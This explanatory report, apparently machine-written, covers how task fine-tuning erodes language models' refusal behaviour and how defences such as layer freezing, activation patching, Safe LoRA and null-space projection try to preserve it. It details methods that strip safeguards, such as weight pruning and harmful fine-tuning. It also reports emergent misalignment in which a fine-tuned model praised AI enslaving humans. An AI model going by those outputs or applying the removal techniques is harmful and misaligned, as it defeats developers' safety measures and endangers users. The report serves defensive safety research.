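# Protecting a language model's safety behaviour while it is fine-tuned for a task

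## How task fine-tuning erodes safety behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it in stages, starting with pretraining, in which they adjust its billions of weights until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model holds a great deal of knowledge, some of it dangerous, and will continue a harmful request about as readily as a harmless one.

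Safety training comes next. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) describes the usual pipeline, which begins with supervised training on curated example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. Preference optimization then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that raters preferred. The resulting model helps with ordinary questions and declines harmful ones. This report calls it the starting model; some authors call it the base or reference model.

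In task fine-tuning, an organisation such as a hospital, bank or software firm continues training a starting model on examples of its own job, often only a few hundred or a few thousand of them. The model gets better at the job but often gets worse at refusing harmful requests, sometimes even when none of the examples contained anything harmful. To counter this, researchers have proposed anchors, which are constraints that keep the model's weights, activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes as it reads) or output probabilities near their starting values during fine-tuning.

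### What the task loss leaves out

Fine-tuning minimizes a loss, a single number that measures how badly the model does on the training examples. For prompts x and desired answers y from a task dataset D, the standard choice is

L(θ) = −E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ log p_θ(y | x) ],

where θ stands for the weights. The loss is small when the model gives the desired answers high probability. Gradient descent works out, for each weight, which small change would reduce L, makes all those changes at once, and repeats.

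Only the examples in D enter this calculation. Suppose D consists of dialogue summaries. If the model starts complying with a request for malware that it used to refuse, L does not change, so no gradient restores the refusal. The same weights produce the summaries and the refusals, so an update meant to improve the summaries also affects the refusals. The general problem is called catastrophic forgetting. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, point out that later training may in this way overwrite safety behaviour learned earlier, and that what remains can resemble patterns from pretraining.

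This argument predicts that refusal will drift, but it doesn't explain why refusal should drift faster than, say, general knowledge, which the task loss also ignores. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest that safety training mostly connects internal representations of harmful content, which the model already has from pretraining, to refusal. On their account, this connection is made late in the network, where a small disturbance can break it. Refusal is also easy to restore, as this would predict. After 100 harmless examples had broken refusal, ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0%. Forcing the answer to open with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in one model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. Guo and colleagues also copied the intact model's final-layer activation into the broken model, which recovered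 96.9% of the margin by which refusal words outscore compliant ones. This is weaker evidence for late damage than it seems, because the output is computed directly from the final layer, so the copy would restore most of the margin wherever the damage lay.

Much task fine-tuning uses a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone. For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, the trainer learns two thin matrices, B with m rows and r columns and A with r rows and n columns, and the model computes with

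W′ = W + BA.

The rank r is small; Guo and colleagues used 32. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, whereas B and A together have about 262,000, so training takes less compute and produces a small file, called an adapter, that people can share and swap. The product BA can change W along at most r directions, but the formula does not prevent those directions from overlapping with the ones that matter for refusal.

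### Four cases

The contents of the training data and the aims of the person training the model matter a good deal. Four cases recur in the literature, and a defence that works in one may not help at all in another.

Fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the training examples were benign, Qi and colleagues reported in 2023. More recently, Guo and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model from Meta, on 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers. This took 25 updates at their settings. They then gave the model harmful requests from a benchmark called HEx-PHI and had another language model judge the replies. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Extra safety training beforehand did not help much. Variants trained on 256 or 10,000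 additional refusals fulfilled none of the requests before fine-tuning, but 85.7% and 59.6% of them afterwards, respectively.

These figures need some care because the training recipe was rough. The same 25 updates lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, and full training on 5,000 examples lowered it to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model had therefore lost general ability as well as safety behaviour. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives clearer evidence that safety behaviour itself eroded, because attack success rose from 7.3% to 63.6% while MMLU fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%. LoRA did even less damage. With 100 examples, the Llama model's attack success was 2.4%, lower than before training, and it reached 44.8% only at 5,000 examples, with MMLU down about three points.

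Fine-tuning on harmless data does not weaken every model's safety equally. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on OpenOrca, a general instruction-following dataset, left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refusing only 61% to 66% of harmful prompts. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical fine-tunes with the models they came from and found that one family (UltraMedical) had become consistently safer, while three others (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) had become less safe. Part of the variation may come from the data. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, found that safeguards weaken more when the task data resemble the data used for the original safety training. Careful data selection has limits, though. When Guo and colleagues picked the 100 Alpaca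 examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful examples, attack success still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples.

In the second case, contaminated fine-tuning, a small share of the data is harmful. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes the typical scenario, in which a customer uploads a dataset for a real task with some harmful request-and-answer pairs mixed in. The finished model still performs the task, so its good accuracy hides the loss of safety. In the experiments of *GradShield* (2026), fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, produced an attack success rate of 95%. Filtering the training data reduced this to 1% and barely changed the task score (0.52 without the filter, 0.53 with it). *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) tested smaller shares, with harmful content embedded in otherwise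 ordinary examples. Altering 5% of the samples gave 51.5% attack success, and altering 1% gave 31.8%.

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on data that are harmful in only one narrow way makes a model behave harmfully in other ways too. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. In reply to innocuous questions, it also asserted that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave violent advice. On questions the researchers had selected, 20% of its answers were misaligned, against 0% for the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the later GPT-4.1. Because the questions were selected,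 these figures are a poor guide to how often a user would meet such an answer by chance, but the selection doesn't easily explain the difference from the original model.

In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the model generalizes from the apparent intent behind the answers as well as from their content. They also tracked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model through training and saw no convenient point to stop, after it had learned the task but before it became misaligned.

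Finally, someone may fine-tune a model specifically to remove its safeguards. Goel and colleagues trained five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters only on harmful examples, using 300 pairs from HEx-PHI for 20 passes through the data. Attack success rose from between 0.3% and 8.7%, depending on the model, to between 96% and 97% on all five. The training pairs and the test came from the same benchmark, which somewhat inflates the final success rates. On four other benchmarks, the average share of harmful responses ranged from 31% to 85%, which is still high enough to consider the safeguards broken.

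### When a defence acts, and who runs the training

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, sort defences by when they act. Before task fine-tuning, a developer can try to make the starting model harder to disturb. During fine-tuning, whoever runs the training can filter the data, freeze some weights, restrict the updates or add a penalty for drifting. Most anchors belong to this stage. Afterwards, one can test and repair the finished model. In their experiments, a defence built for one stage rarely held against attacks launched at another.

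A fine-tuned model's safety behaviour can be improved without further training. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compute a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts, and write the starting model's direction into the weights of the fine-tuned one. They tested a simple version of this method on a medical fine-tune of Llama-2-7B-chat. Before the repair, that model fulfilled none of the plain harmful prompts, but 31% of attacks by GCG, an automated search for strings of text that defeat refusal, succeeded. The repair cut that rate to 4%. It helped less against an attacker who manipulates how the model samples its words and drops the usual chat format, where success fell from 18.4% to 10.8%.

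Who controls the training run matters at least as much as timing. In provider-run training, a company keeps the weights on its own servers, fine-tunes the model on data the customer uploads, and gives the customer access to the result. With released weights, anyone can download the model and train it on their own machines. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) gives examples of the results. It drew its test models from small open-weight models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. The derivatives include coding assistants and function-calling models, as well as versions that their makers trained on harmful data or deliberately modified to remove refusal.

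A constraint applied during training can be enforced on others only when the provider runs the fine-tuning. Frozen layers, restrictions on updates and penalties in the loss are all part of the training program, which a customer who supplies only data cannot change. Anyone with released weights can write a training program without them. For released weights, the developer therefore has to build protection into the model beforehand, and that protection has to survive data, learning rates and training lengths that somebody else chooses. An organization that downloads a model can still guard against its own accidents by anchoring its fine-tuning or patching a model it got from a third party, but this doesn't stop other people from removing the safety behaviour on purpose.

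### What a defence has to be judged on

A defence should preserve safety behaviour while still letting the model learn the task, since a model that cannot change at all stays as safe as it was but learns nothing. Evaluations therefore report at least two numbers. *Antibody* (2026) uses the pair common in work on contaminated data, the harmful score (the percentage of responses that a moderation model flags) and accuracy on the fine-tuning task. Its default test trains Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples built around GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 20% of the examples harmful.

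A defence can score well on these two numbers and still be flawed, usually without anyone intending to game them. The Llama model that fell to near-guessing on MMLU shows why evaluations must also measure general ability outside the task. They must check coherence too, because a model that produces gibberish never gives usable harmful instructions and so may look very safe. A model that refuses everything, including a nurse's question about a lethal dose, may look just as safe, which is why needless refusals count against a defence. Li and colleagues define safety drift to include refusing benign requests too often as well as refusing harmful ones too seldom. Too few evaluations are thorough, but Chhabra and colleagues check most of the list: attack success on plain and adversarial prompts, general language tasks, knowledge of the medical, legal or financial domain, and false refusals.

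Most studies of fine-tuning take a narrow view of safety. They measure whether the model refuses harmful requests, which is convenient because sets of harmful prompts already exist and a classifier can score the replies. Refusal is one disposition, a stable tendency that shows across many prompts. Others include honesty and not flattering the user. Fine-tuning can damage one disposition while leaving another largely intact. Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code typically went on refusing explicit harmful requests while giving malicious answers to innocent questions, a broad misalignment that did not appear in control models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code models would have passed a test of refusal alone, so it matters which dispositions an anchor's evaluation covered. A few evaluations cover more than refusal. *In-Training Defenses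 against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), for instance, compares defences on broad misalignment and on whether the model can still learn harmless tasks.

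## Freezing the layers or neurons that carry refusal

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the activations from the layer below, adds a correction computed with its own weights, and passes the result up. The top layer's activations determine the probabilities of the next token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Localization means finding the parts of a network that a particular behaviour depends on, which may be layers, single weights or directions in activation space. If refusal depends on a small part, the obvious defence is to leave that part unchanged during task fine-tuning.

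In ordinary gradient descent, each weight θᵢ changes in proportion to its gradient gᵢ. Freezing adds a mask mᵢ, which is 0 for a protected weight and 1 for any other:

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η mᵢ gᵢ,

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. The protected weights end training with exactly the values they had in the starting model, so freezing is the strictest kind of anchor. It is also cheap, since the trainer has fewer weights to update. But the guarantee covers only the weights themselves. A frozen layer still receives different activations if training has changed the layers below it, and the layers above it can learn to use its output differently.

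### Freezing individual weights

An early test of the idea came from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They looked for weights that matter for refusal and for little else. (They call these weights neurons, though each is a single entry in a weight matrix.) For every weight they computed the score

I(Wᵢⱼ) = average over examples of | Wᵢⱼ · ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ |,

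which estimates how much the loss L would change if that weight were zero. They did this once on harmful requests paired with refusals and once on ordinary instructions, and kept the weights that ranked high on the first list but not on the second.

Deleting the top safety weights without the subtraction stopped Llama-2-7B-chat from refusing, but it also lowered the model's average accuracy on six general language tasks from 0.58 to about 0.35. With the subtraction, deleting fewer than 3% of the weights raised attack success close to 100%, while accuracy stayed above 0.5.

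Wei and colleagues repeated the exercise with low-rank components. They found the output directions that a weight matrix W uses most on the safety examples and those it uses most on ordinary ones, and wrote Πˢ and Πᵘ for the projections onto each set. They then subtracted from W the matrix

ΔW = (I − Πᵘ) Πˢ W,

which contains the safety directions with any overlap with the ordinary ones taken out. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks was enough to break refusal. In one setting, attack success on plain harmful prompts reached 71% with accuracy still at 0.58.

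These experiments show that refusal needs a small set of weights, but not that keeping those weights intact is enough to preserve it. Wei and colleagues froze the top-scoring safety weights and fine-tuned the model on Alpaca examples, and this mostly failed to preserve refusal. With ten examples, freezing 67% of the weights cut attack success from 53% to 23%. With 100 examples, it cut attack success only from 94% to 89%, and freezing 48% or less made no difference. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways through the unfrozen weights that bypass the old safety mechanism.

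*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports that the neurons involved in safety overlap heavily with those involved in helpfulness, so freezing enough weights to cover all the safety neurons would also block much of the learning a new task needs.

Later tests on ordinary task data gave mixed results. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) froze safety-relevant weights in a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B. Freezing 10%, 30% and 50% of all the model's weights reduced attack success from 53.8% to 34.0%, 21.4% and 18.4%, respectively, averaged over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get past refusal). But SN-Tune, an earlier method that freezes neurons selected as critical for safety, did worse than no protection in most of their comparisons. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attack success was 54.4%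 with SN-Tune and 9.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. The SN-Tune figure deserves some caution because they were testing a rival to their own method. The choice of weights evidently matters a great deal, though, because their own simple mask, which froze the weights with the largest gradients on safety examples, cut attack success on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 20.8% to 9.2% and lowered accuracy on school mathematics by less than one point.

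Kim and colleagues argue that single weights are the wrong unit to freeze, because safety-relevant information is spread over many of them. Their method first changes the coordinates of each layer's weights. It collects the layer's incoming activations on safety examples in a matrix H, computes the decomposition HHᵀ = UΣUᵀ, and rewrites the weights as W̃ = WU. Each column of W̃ corresponds to one direction in the activations, and some directions are more strongly present in the safety examples than others. The method then freezes the 10% of entries in W̃ with the largest safety gradients and trains the rest. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, attack success was 6.9%, modestly lower than the 9.2% with the plain mask, and mathematics accuracy fell by a further 1.4 points.

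### Freezing whole layers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for a contiguous block of layers instead. They gave a model pairs of questions, either two harmless ones or one harmless and one harmful, and measured how similar the two activation vectors at the last token were at each layer. In the first few layers, both kinds of pair were about as similar. Somewhere in the middle layers, the vectors in the harmless-harmful pairs began to diverge faster than those in the harmless pairs, and the gap later levelled off. The pretrained versions showed no such gap.

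To refine this rough location, Li and colleagues multiplied the weights of a candidate block of layers by a constant such as 1.2 and counted how often the model refused 721 harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Amplifying layers that carry refusal should increase these needless refusals, while including an irrelevant layer in the block should weaken the effect. Llama-2-7b-chat refused 169 questions with no scaling, 297 with layers 6 to 14 scaled, and 189 when layer 5 was added. They therefore took layers 6 to 14 as the safety layers. The same procedure gave layers 6 to 12 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

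Their defence, Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), freezes these layers and trains all the others. Fine-tuning all of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless examples raised the share of 520 harmful questions that it answered from 5.8% to 44.4%, whereas with SPPFT the share rose only to 9.6%. Scores on the task and on MMLU hardly changed. The gap was wider when the training answers all opened with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, the answer is". In that case, Microsoft's small Phi-3 model answered 87.7% of the harmful questions after full fine-tuning and 3.3% after SPPFT. When Li and colleagues instead froze the layers before or after the safety layers in Llama-3, the share was 59.4% and 37.3% respectively, so the position of the frozen block mattered.

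Their results were less encouraging when they mixed harmful examples into 1,000 harmless ones and fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on the mixture. With 50 harmful examples, the model answered 7.9% of harmful questions after SPPFT and 26.0% after full fine-tuning. With 100, the figures were 25.6% and 53.7%. With 200, they were 68.3% and 93.5%, so even with SPPFT the model had lost most of its refusals.

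### Activation patching

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) tests the reasoning behind such defences more directly. It cites several findings that seem to support freezing, including the safety layers and the discovery by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in activation space mediates refusal. Lee, Lee and colleagues wanted to know whether locating refusal in a model is enough to let a defender protect it there.

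They used six safety-trained models from four pretrained families: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Tulu-3-8B (also built on Llama 3.1), OLMo-2 in two sizes, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. They fine-tuned each with LoRA on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, repeating each setting three times. They then gave the fine-tuned models harmful prompts from the AdvBench benchmark and counted refusals by looking for explicit refusal phrases near the start of each answer, discarding incoherent text. They also used Llama-Guard, Meta's safety classifier, to judge whether each answer was unsafe.

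After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the models had almost entirely stopped refusing, but their activations still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier (a probe) on the clean model's activations and applied it unchanged to the compromised model. In 72 tests, the probability that it scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one ranged from 0.75 to 0.995. Similar probes trained on pretrained models with no safety training reached 0.91 to 0.94. This is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' inference from the missing gap that pretrained models cannot tell the two apart. A comparison of whole activation vectors can easily miss a difference that a trained classifier detects. The result fits better with Guo and colleagues' view that safety training links refusal to an ability to recognise harmful prompts that the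 model already has.

Lee and colleagues used activation patching to find where that connection had broken. This means copying activations from one run of a network into another and checking whether the behaviour changes.

1. Take the clean model, which refuses, and the compromised model, which no longer does. Give both the same harmful request.
2. Choose a layer, say layer 15. Run the clean model and record its activations at that layer for every token of the request.
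3. Run the compromised model, but at layer 15 replace its activations with the recorded ones. Its remaining layers, which still contain everything they learned from the harmful examples, finish the computation and produce a token.
4. Add that token to the text of both models and repeat the copying for the next token, until the answer is complete.
5. Count the refusals over a set of prompts, then start again with a different layer.

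A patch at layer 15 undoes the changes that the damaged layers up to that point made to the activations. If the model then refuses, the damage that stopped refusal was in layer 15 or earlier, and the updates to later layers were not enough on their own to stop it. If the model still complies, some later layer is corrupting the clean activations. Guo and colleagues copied only the final layer's activation, but a sweep over many layers can show how far into the network the damage extends.

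In Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, refusal recovered abruptly between layers 12 and 15. Patching at layer 12 restored it on 0% to 5% of prompts, while patching at layer 15 restored it on 77% to 91%, close to the clean model's 92% to 96%. Lee and colleagues define the transition depth as the shallowest measured layer at which patching recovers at least half the refusal produced by patching the last layer. This depth was layer 15 in all three runs. To check whether any patch from the clean model would cause refusal, they copied its activations for an unrelated harmless prompt, and refusal never exceeded 10%.

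### What happened when they froze those layers

The patching result suggests freezing every layer up to the transition depth as a defence. Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 of the Llama model and repeated the fine-tuning on the other 14 layers. They went past layer 15 because the average transition depth in an earlier set of runs was 17.

With five harmful examples, the frozen model still refused 91% to 96% of harmful prompts, as often as the clean model, while the same training without a freeze left refusal at 0% to 5%. Because a freeze might help merely by leaving fewer weights to train, a control run froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network. It kept refusal at only 16% to 24%, so the position of the frozen layers accounts for most of the benefit. The freeze still worked with ten examples but had failed by 25, and at 100 the model refused 0% to 1% of prompts.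 The other five models, each frozen up to its own transition depth, also refused only 0% to 3% at 100 examples.

This attack does not require knowing which layers are frozen, although Lee and colleagues describe an attacker who does know. The data and the loss are the same as before, and gradient descent adjusts whichever weights are not frozen, so a customer who didn't know about the freeze would get the same result by uploading the same file.

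The result doesn't depend on LoRA or on Lee and colleagues' choice of layers. They got the same outcome when they trained all the unfrozen weights directly. They also froze the layers that Li and colleagues had published for four models and trained on 100 harmful examples. Refusal ended between 0% and 19%, and freezing the published layers worked no better overall than freezing equally wide blocks of higher layers. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference from the original SPPFT results to the data, which they describe as ordinary or backdoor examples. They overlook the mixtures with harmful examples that Li and colleagues also tested, but protection weakened there too as the number of harmful examples grew.

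### Why the damage moved

Lee and colleagues then repeated the patching sweep on the Llama model they had trained with layers 0 to 17 frozen. The transition depth had moved from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28. Part of this shift is unavoidable, because the frozen layers are identical in the clean and compromised models. Copying activations between them changes nothing, so the transition has to lie above layer 17. It could still have been at layer 18, but patching at layers 18, 21 and 24 restored almost nothing, so layers further up were corrupting the clean activations they received. When they froze only layers 0 to 5, which left the original site trainable, the depth stayed at 15.

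The shifts were smaller in the other models, with the transition two layers above the frozen block in Tulu and the smaller OLMo, and four to nine layers above it in Qwen. Patching in the opposite direction supported the Llama result. When Lee and colleagues copied layer 28 activations from the model trained with the frozen block into the clean model, the clean model's refusals fell from at least 93% to zero. Activations from a model fine-tuned on harmless data preserved 78% to 85% of the refusals.

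The evidence therefore supports the view that refusal can be broken at layers other than those where it can be restored. Patching shows where one training run damaged refusal. In the unrestricted run, a clean state at layer 15 restored refusal despite the updates to layers 18 to 31. When the lower layers were frozen, training changed the upper layers in ways that removed refusal on their own. This is possible because refusal depends on the whole path from the request to the output, so changes at many points can interrupt it. In the clean model, for example, removing the refusal direction at the final layer alone eliminated refusal.

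The attack worked on all six models even when only the bottom four layers were trainable. Refusal fell to between 0% and 32%, and Llama-Guard judged at least half of the answers unsafe. This is a problem for any method that, like SPPFT, freezes a block of layers in the middle. Leaving only the top four layers trainable still broke refusal on five of the models, and in the Llama model a single trainable layer at the top was enough. The exception was the 13-billion-parameter OLMo model, which kept refusing 90% to 96% of prompts when only its last layer could change and gave no answers that Llama-Guard judged unsafe. Freezing that many layers can work on some models, but it leaves very little of the network free to learn a task.

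### What freezing still protects

The freeze helped more than refusal counts suggest. Llama-Guard rated all six models less harmful with the freeze than without it, even at 100 harmful examples. The larger OLMo model's share of unsafe answers fell from 89–95% to 23–63%, though the Llama model's fell only slightly. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere had almost no such effect. Many of the additional safe answers contained no standard refusal phrase. For example, when asked for a program to steal a company's data, the frozen Llama model repeated the request and added that it was illegal and unethical. Across all six models, safe answers that were not explicit refusals rose from 7% to 30% of the total. The freeze still did not make the models as safe as the clean ones, which gave unsafe answers to fewer than one prompt in ten.

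The more practical benefit is protection when only some of the fine-tuning examples are harmful, since a provider can reject a file that contains only harmful ones. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 100 examples, of which 5%, 15% or 35% were harmful.

| Harmful share of the 100 examples | Refusal, no freeze | Refusal, layers 0–17 frozen | Refusal, layers 14–31 frozen (control) | Unsafe answers, no freeze | Unsafe answers, layers 0–17 frozen |
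|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% | 78–94% | 8–16% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% | 82–98% | 42–66% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% | 98–100% | 64–86% |

At 5% the freeze preserved most of the model's refusals, and the model still learned its task. Its loss on held-out task examples fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, nearly as far as without the freeze (1.44 to 1.53). The control, which froze the upper layers, reached a lower loss of about 1.36, so freezing the lower layers does hinder task learning somewhat.

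Lee and colleagues used only 100 examples, so 5% means five harmful ones, and their experiment can't separate the effect of the number of harmful examples from that of their share. Li and colleagues' results suggest that dilution helps. Their frozen Llama-2 model answered only 7.9% of harmful questions after training on 50 harmful examples mixed with 1,000 harmless ones, whereas Lee and colleagues' freeze had mostly failed by 15 in 100. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models, learning rates and measures of harm. Whoever prepares the training file decides how many harmful examples it contains, so Lee and colleagues present the freeze as protection against accidents, not against someone who chooses the fraction. They recommend that researchers report the amount of harmful data at which such a defence fails as well as the range in which it helps.

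## Projecting weight updates away from safety-critical directions

Projection restricts the direction of the whole weight update. Every weight can change, but only in combinations that leave a chosen part of the model's behaviour unchanged. Freezing instead fixes particular weights, so training can still undo refusal through the others.

A projector is a matrix that keeps one part of a vector and discards the rest. If u is a vector of length one, uuᵀx is the part of x that lies along u, and (I − uuᵀ)x is the remainder, where I is the identity matrix. For several such vectors at right angles to one another, the projector is UUᵀ, where U is the matrix with those vectors as its columns.

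Researchers use "projection" for four different operations on a fine-tuning update. The first keeps only the part of the update inside a subspace derived from the model's own safety training. The second removes the part that would act on harmful prompts. The third corrects each gradient step that conflicts with a safety gradient. The fourth splits the update in two by how sensitive the loss is to each part, and limits one of them.

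The side on which the projector multiplies the update also matters. A weight matrix W turns an input activation x into an output Wx, and fine-tuning adds ΔWx to that output. Multiplying on the left, as in CΔW, limits the outputs the update can produce, while multiplying on the right, as in ΔWP, limits the inputs it can act on.

### Keeping only what lies in an alignment subspace

Safety training carried the weights from the pretrained model to the starting model, so one plausible guess is that safe changes are the ones that resemble that movement. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, build on this guess. For each weight matrix that LoRA updates, they compute

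V = W_aligned − W_unaligned,

the difference between the starting model's weights and the pretrained model's. Meta publishes both versions of its Llama models, so the method needs no data and no further training. The projector onto the output directions that V spans is

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

but it takes about two seconds to compute, and they mostly use a substitute that is some 250 times faster,

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖_F,

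where ‖V‖_F is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. Safe LoRA acts once, after ordinary LoRA training has finished:

1. For each layer, compute the projected update CΔW.
2. Measure the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW, treating each matrix as one long vector. A value near 1 means that the projection hardly turns the update.
3. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise keep ΔW.

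In their most realistic test, Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no refusal keyword. The attack success rate was 45.5% after ordinary LoRA training and 8.8% after Safe LoRA. The summary score (ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary) fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%, compared with 34% for the starting model. They projected seven layers, about 11% of the total. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed about 35% of its layers projected, which cut attack success from 20.6% to 10.3%. When the Llama-2 model was trained on about 50,000 harmless Alpaca examples, Safe LoRA cut its attack success rate from 86.7% to 6.7%.

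It is less clear that the projection works for the reason given. Hsu and colleagues describe the weights as square matrices, and for a square V the inverse in Ĉ exists only if V has full rank. Ĉ is then the identity, and the projection changes nothing. Their runs with Ĉ did restore safety, so the computation presumably departed from the formula, perhaps through numerical error. The faster C does change the update, but applying it twice gives a different result from applying it once, so it isn't strictly a projector. It scales the update along each output direction in proportion to the square of V's strength there, so it can shrink the update as well as turn it.

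Shrinkage alone might explain the result on 100 purely harmful examples, where they projected every layer. Attack success fell from 95.8% to 3.03%, the same as the starting model's. The score on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks that GPT-4 marks out of ten, was 6.34, against 6.31 for the starting model. Erasing nearly the whole update would give the same numbers, so the result doesn't show that the subspace separates safe learning from unsafe learning, though erasing the update is fine when the data contain nothing worth learning. V also includes every other change between the two published models, such as learning to hold a conversation, and later work questions whether such a subspace is specific to safety.

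Results from other groups are mixed, and they come from papers that propose rival methods. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on harmless competition mathematics problems, and Safe LoRA lowered attack success from 5.8% to 3.9% and accuracy from 25.3% to 22.0%. In another test, they gave the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B safety training and then fine-tuned it on school mathematics. Safe LoRA lowered attack success from 47.5% to 10.3%, but accuracy fell from 57.2% to 48.4%. The threshold also has to be set for each model, and *SafeMERGE* (2025) reports tuning it between 0.1 and 1.0.

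Part of the drawback comes from the all-or-nothing replacement, which may discard everything outside the subspace. *CSULoRA* (2026) proposes a gentler version that leaves the part of the update inside the subspace untouched, weakens the other parts according to their relative size, and looks for the result closest to the original update.

### Removing the effect on harmful prompts

Unlike Safe LoRA, null-space projection uses prompts, and it aims for a weight update that has no effect when the input is harmful. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this projection in its GuardSpace method, which applies throughout fine-tuning.

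Run the starting model on a set of harmful prompts and record the activation that enters a given layer at every token. Put these activations side by side as the columns of a matrix X, with n rows for a layer that has n inputs. The requirement is

ΔW X = 0,

because then (W + ΔW)X = WX, and the layer's output on those prompts stays the same. Ordinary training won't produce such an update by itself. But if some matrix P satisfies PX = 0, then ΔWP meets the requirement whatever ΔW is. P can be built as follows.

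1. Compute C = XXᵀ. (Zhang, Yang and colleagues call this the covariance matrix, though they don't subtract the mean. It has nothing to do with the C of Safe LoRA.) Its size is n by n however many prompts there are.
2. Take its singular value decomposition, C = QΛQᵀ. The columns q₁, …, qₙ of Q are directions at right angles to one another, and Λ holds one number λᵢ for each. Since λᵢ = qᵢᵀXXᵀqᵢ = ‖Xᵀqᵢ‖², this number is the total squared size of the harmful activations along qᵢ.
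3. Collect the directions with λᵢ = 0 in a matrix Q̂. No harmful activation has any component along them, so Q̂ᵀX = 0.
4. Set P = Q̂Q̂ᵀ. Then PX = Q̂(Q̂ᵀX) = 0.

With LoRA, the layer computes with W + BAP instead of W + BA, and B and A can take any values during training. If every trained layer has such a projector, the network's output on a recorded prompt is unchanged. The first layer's output stays the same, so the second layer receives the same activations as before, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer.

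In practice, hardly any λᵢ in step 3 would be exactly zero. A layer of Llama-2-7B has 4,096 inputs, and 520 prompts of 20 tokens each would give 10,400 activations, enough to have some component along nearly every direction. One therefore has to choose a cutoff and build P from the directions whose λᵢ fall below it. A higher cutoff leaves more room for learning but weakens the guarantee.

A two-dimensional example shows the drawback. Suppose a harmful prompt gives the activation h = (1, 0), a benign one gives b = (0.8, 0.6), and training produces an update ΔW with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). Without protection, the update adds (1, 0) to the output on the harmful prompt and (1.4, 0) on the benign prompt.

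Here X is the single column h, so C has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Its directions are (1, 0), with λ = 1, and (0, 1), with λ = 0. The projector keeps only (0, 1), so P has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), and ΔWP has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). The effect on the harmful input falls from 1 to 0, as intended, but the effect on the benign input also falls, from 1.4 to 0.6.

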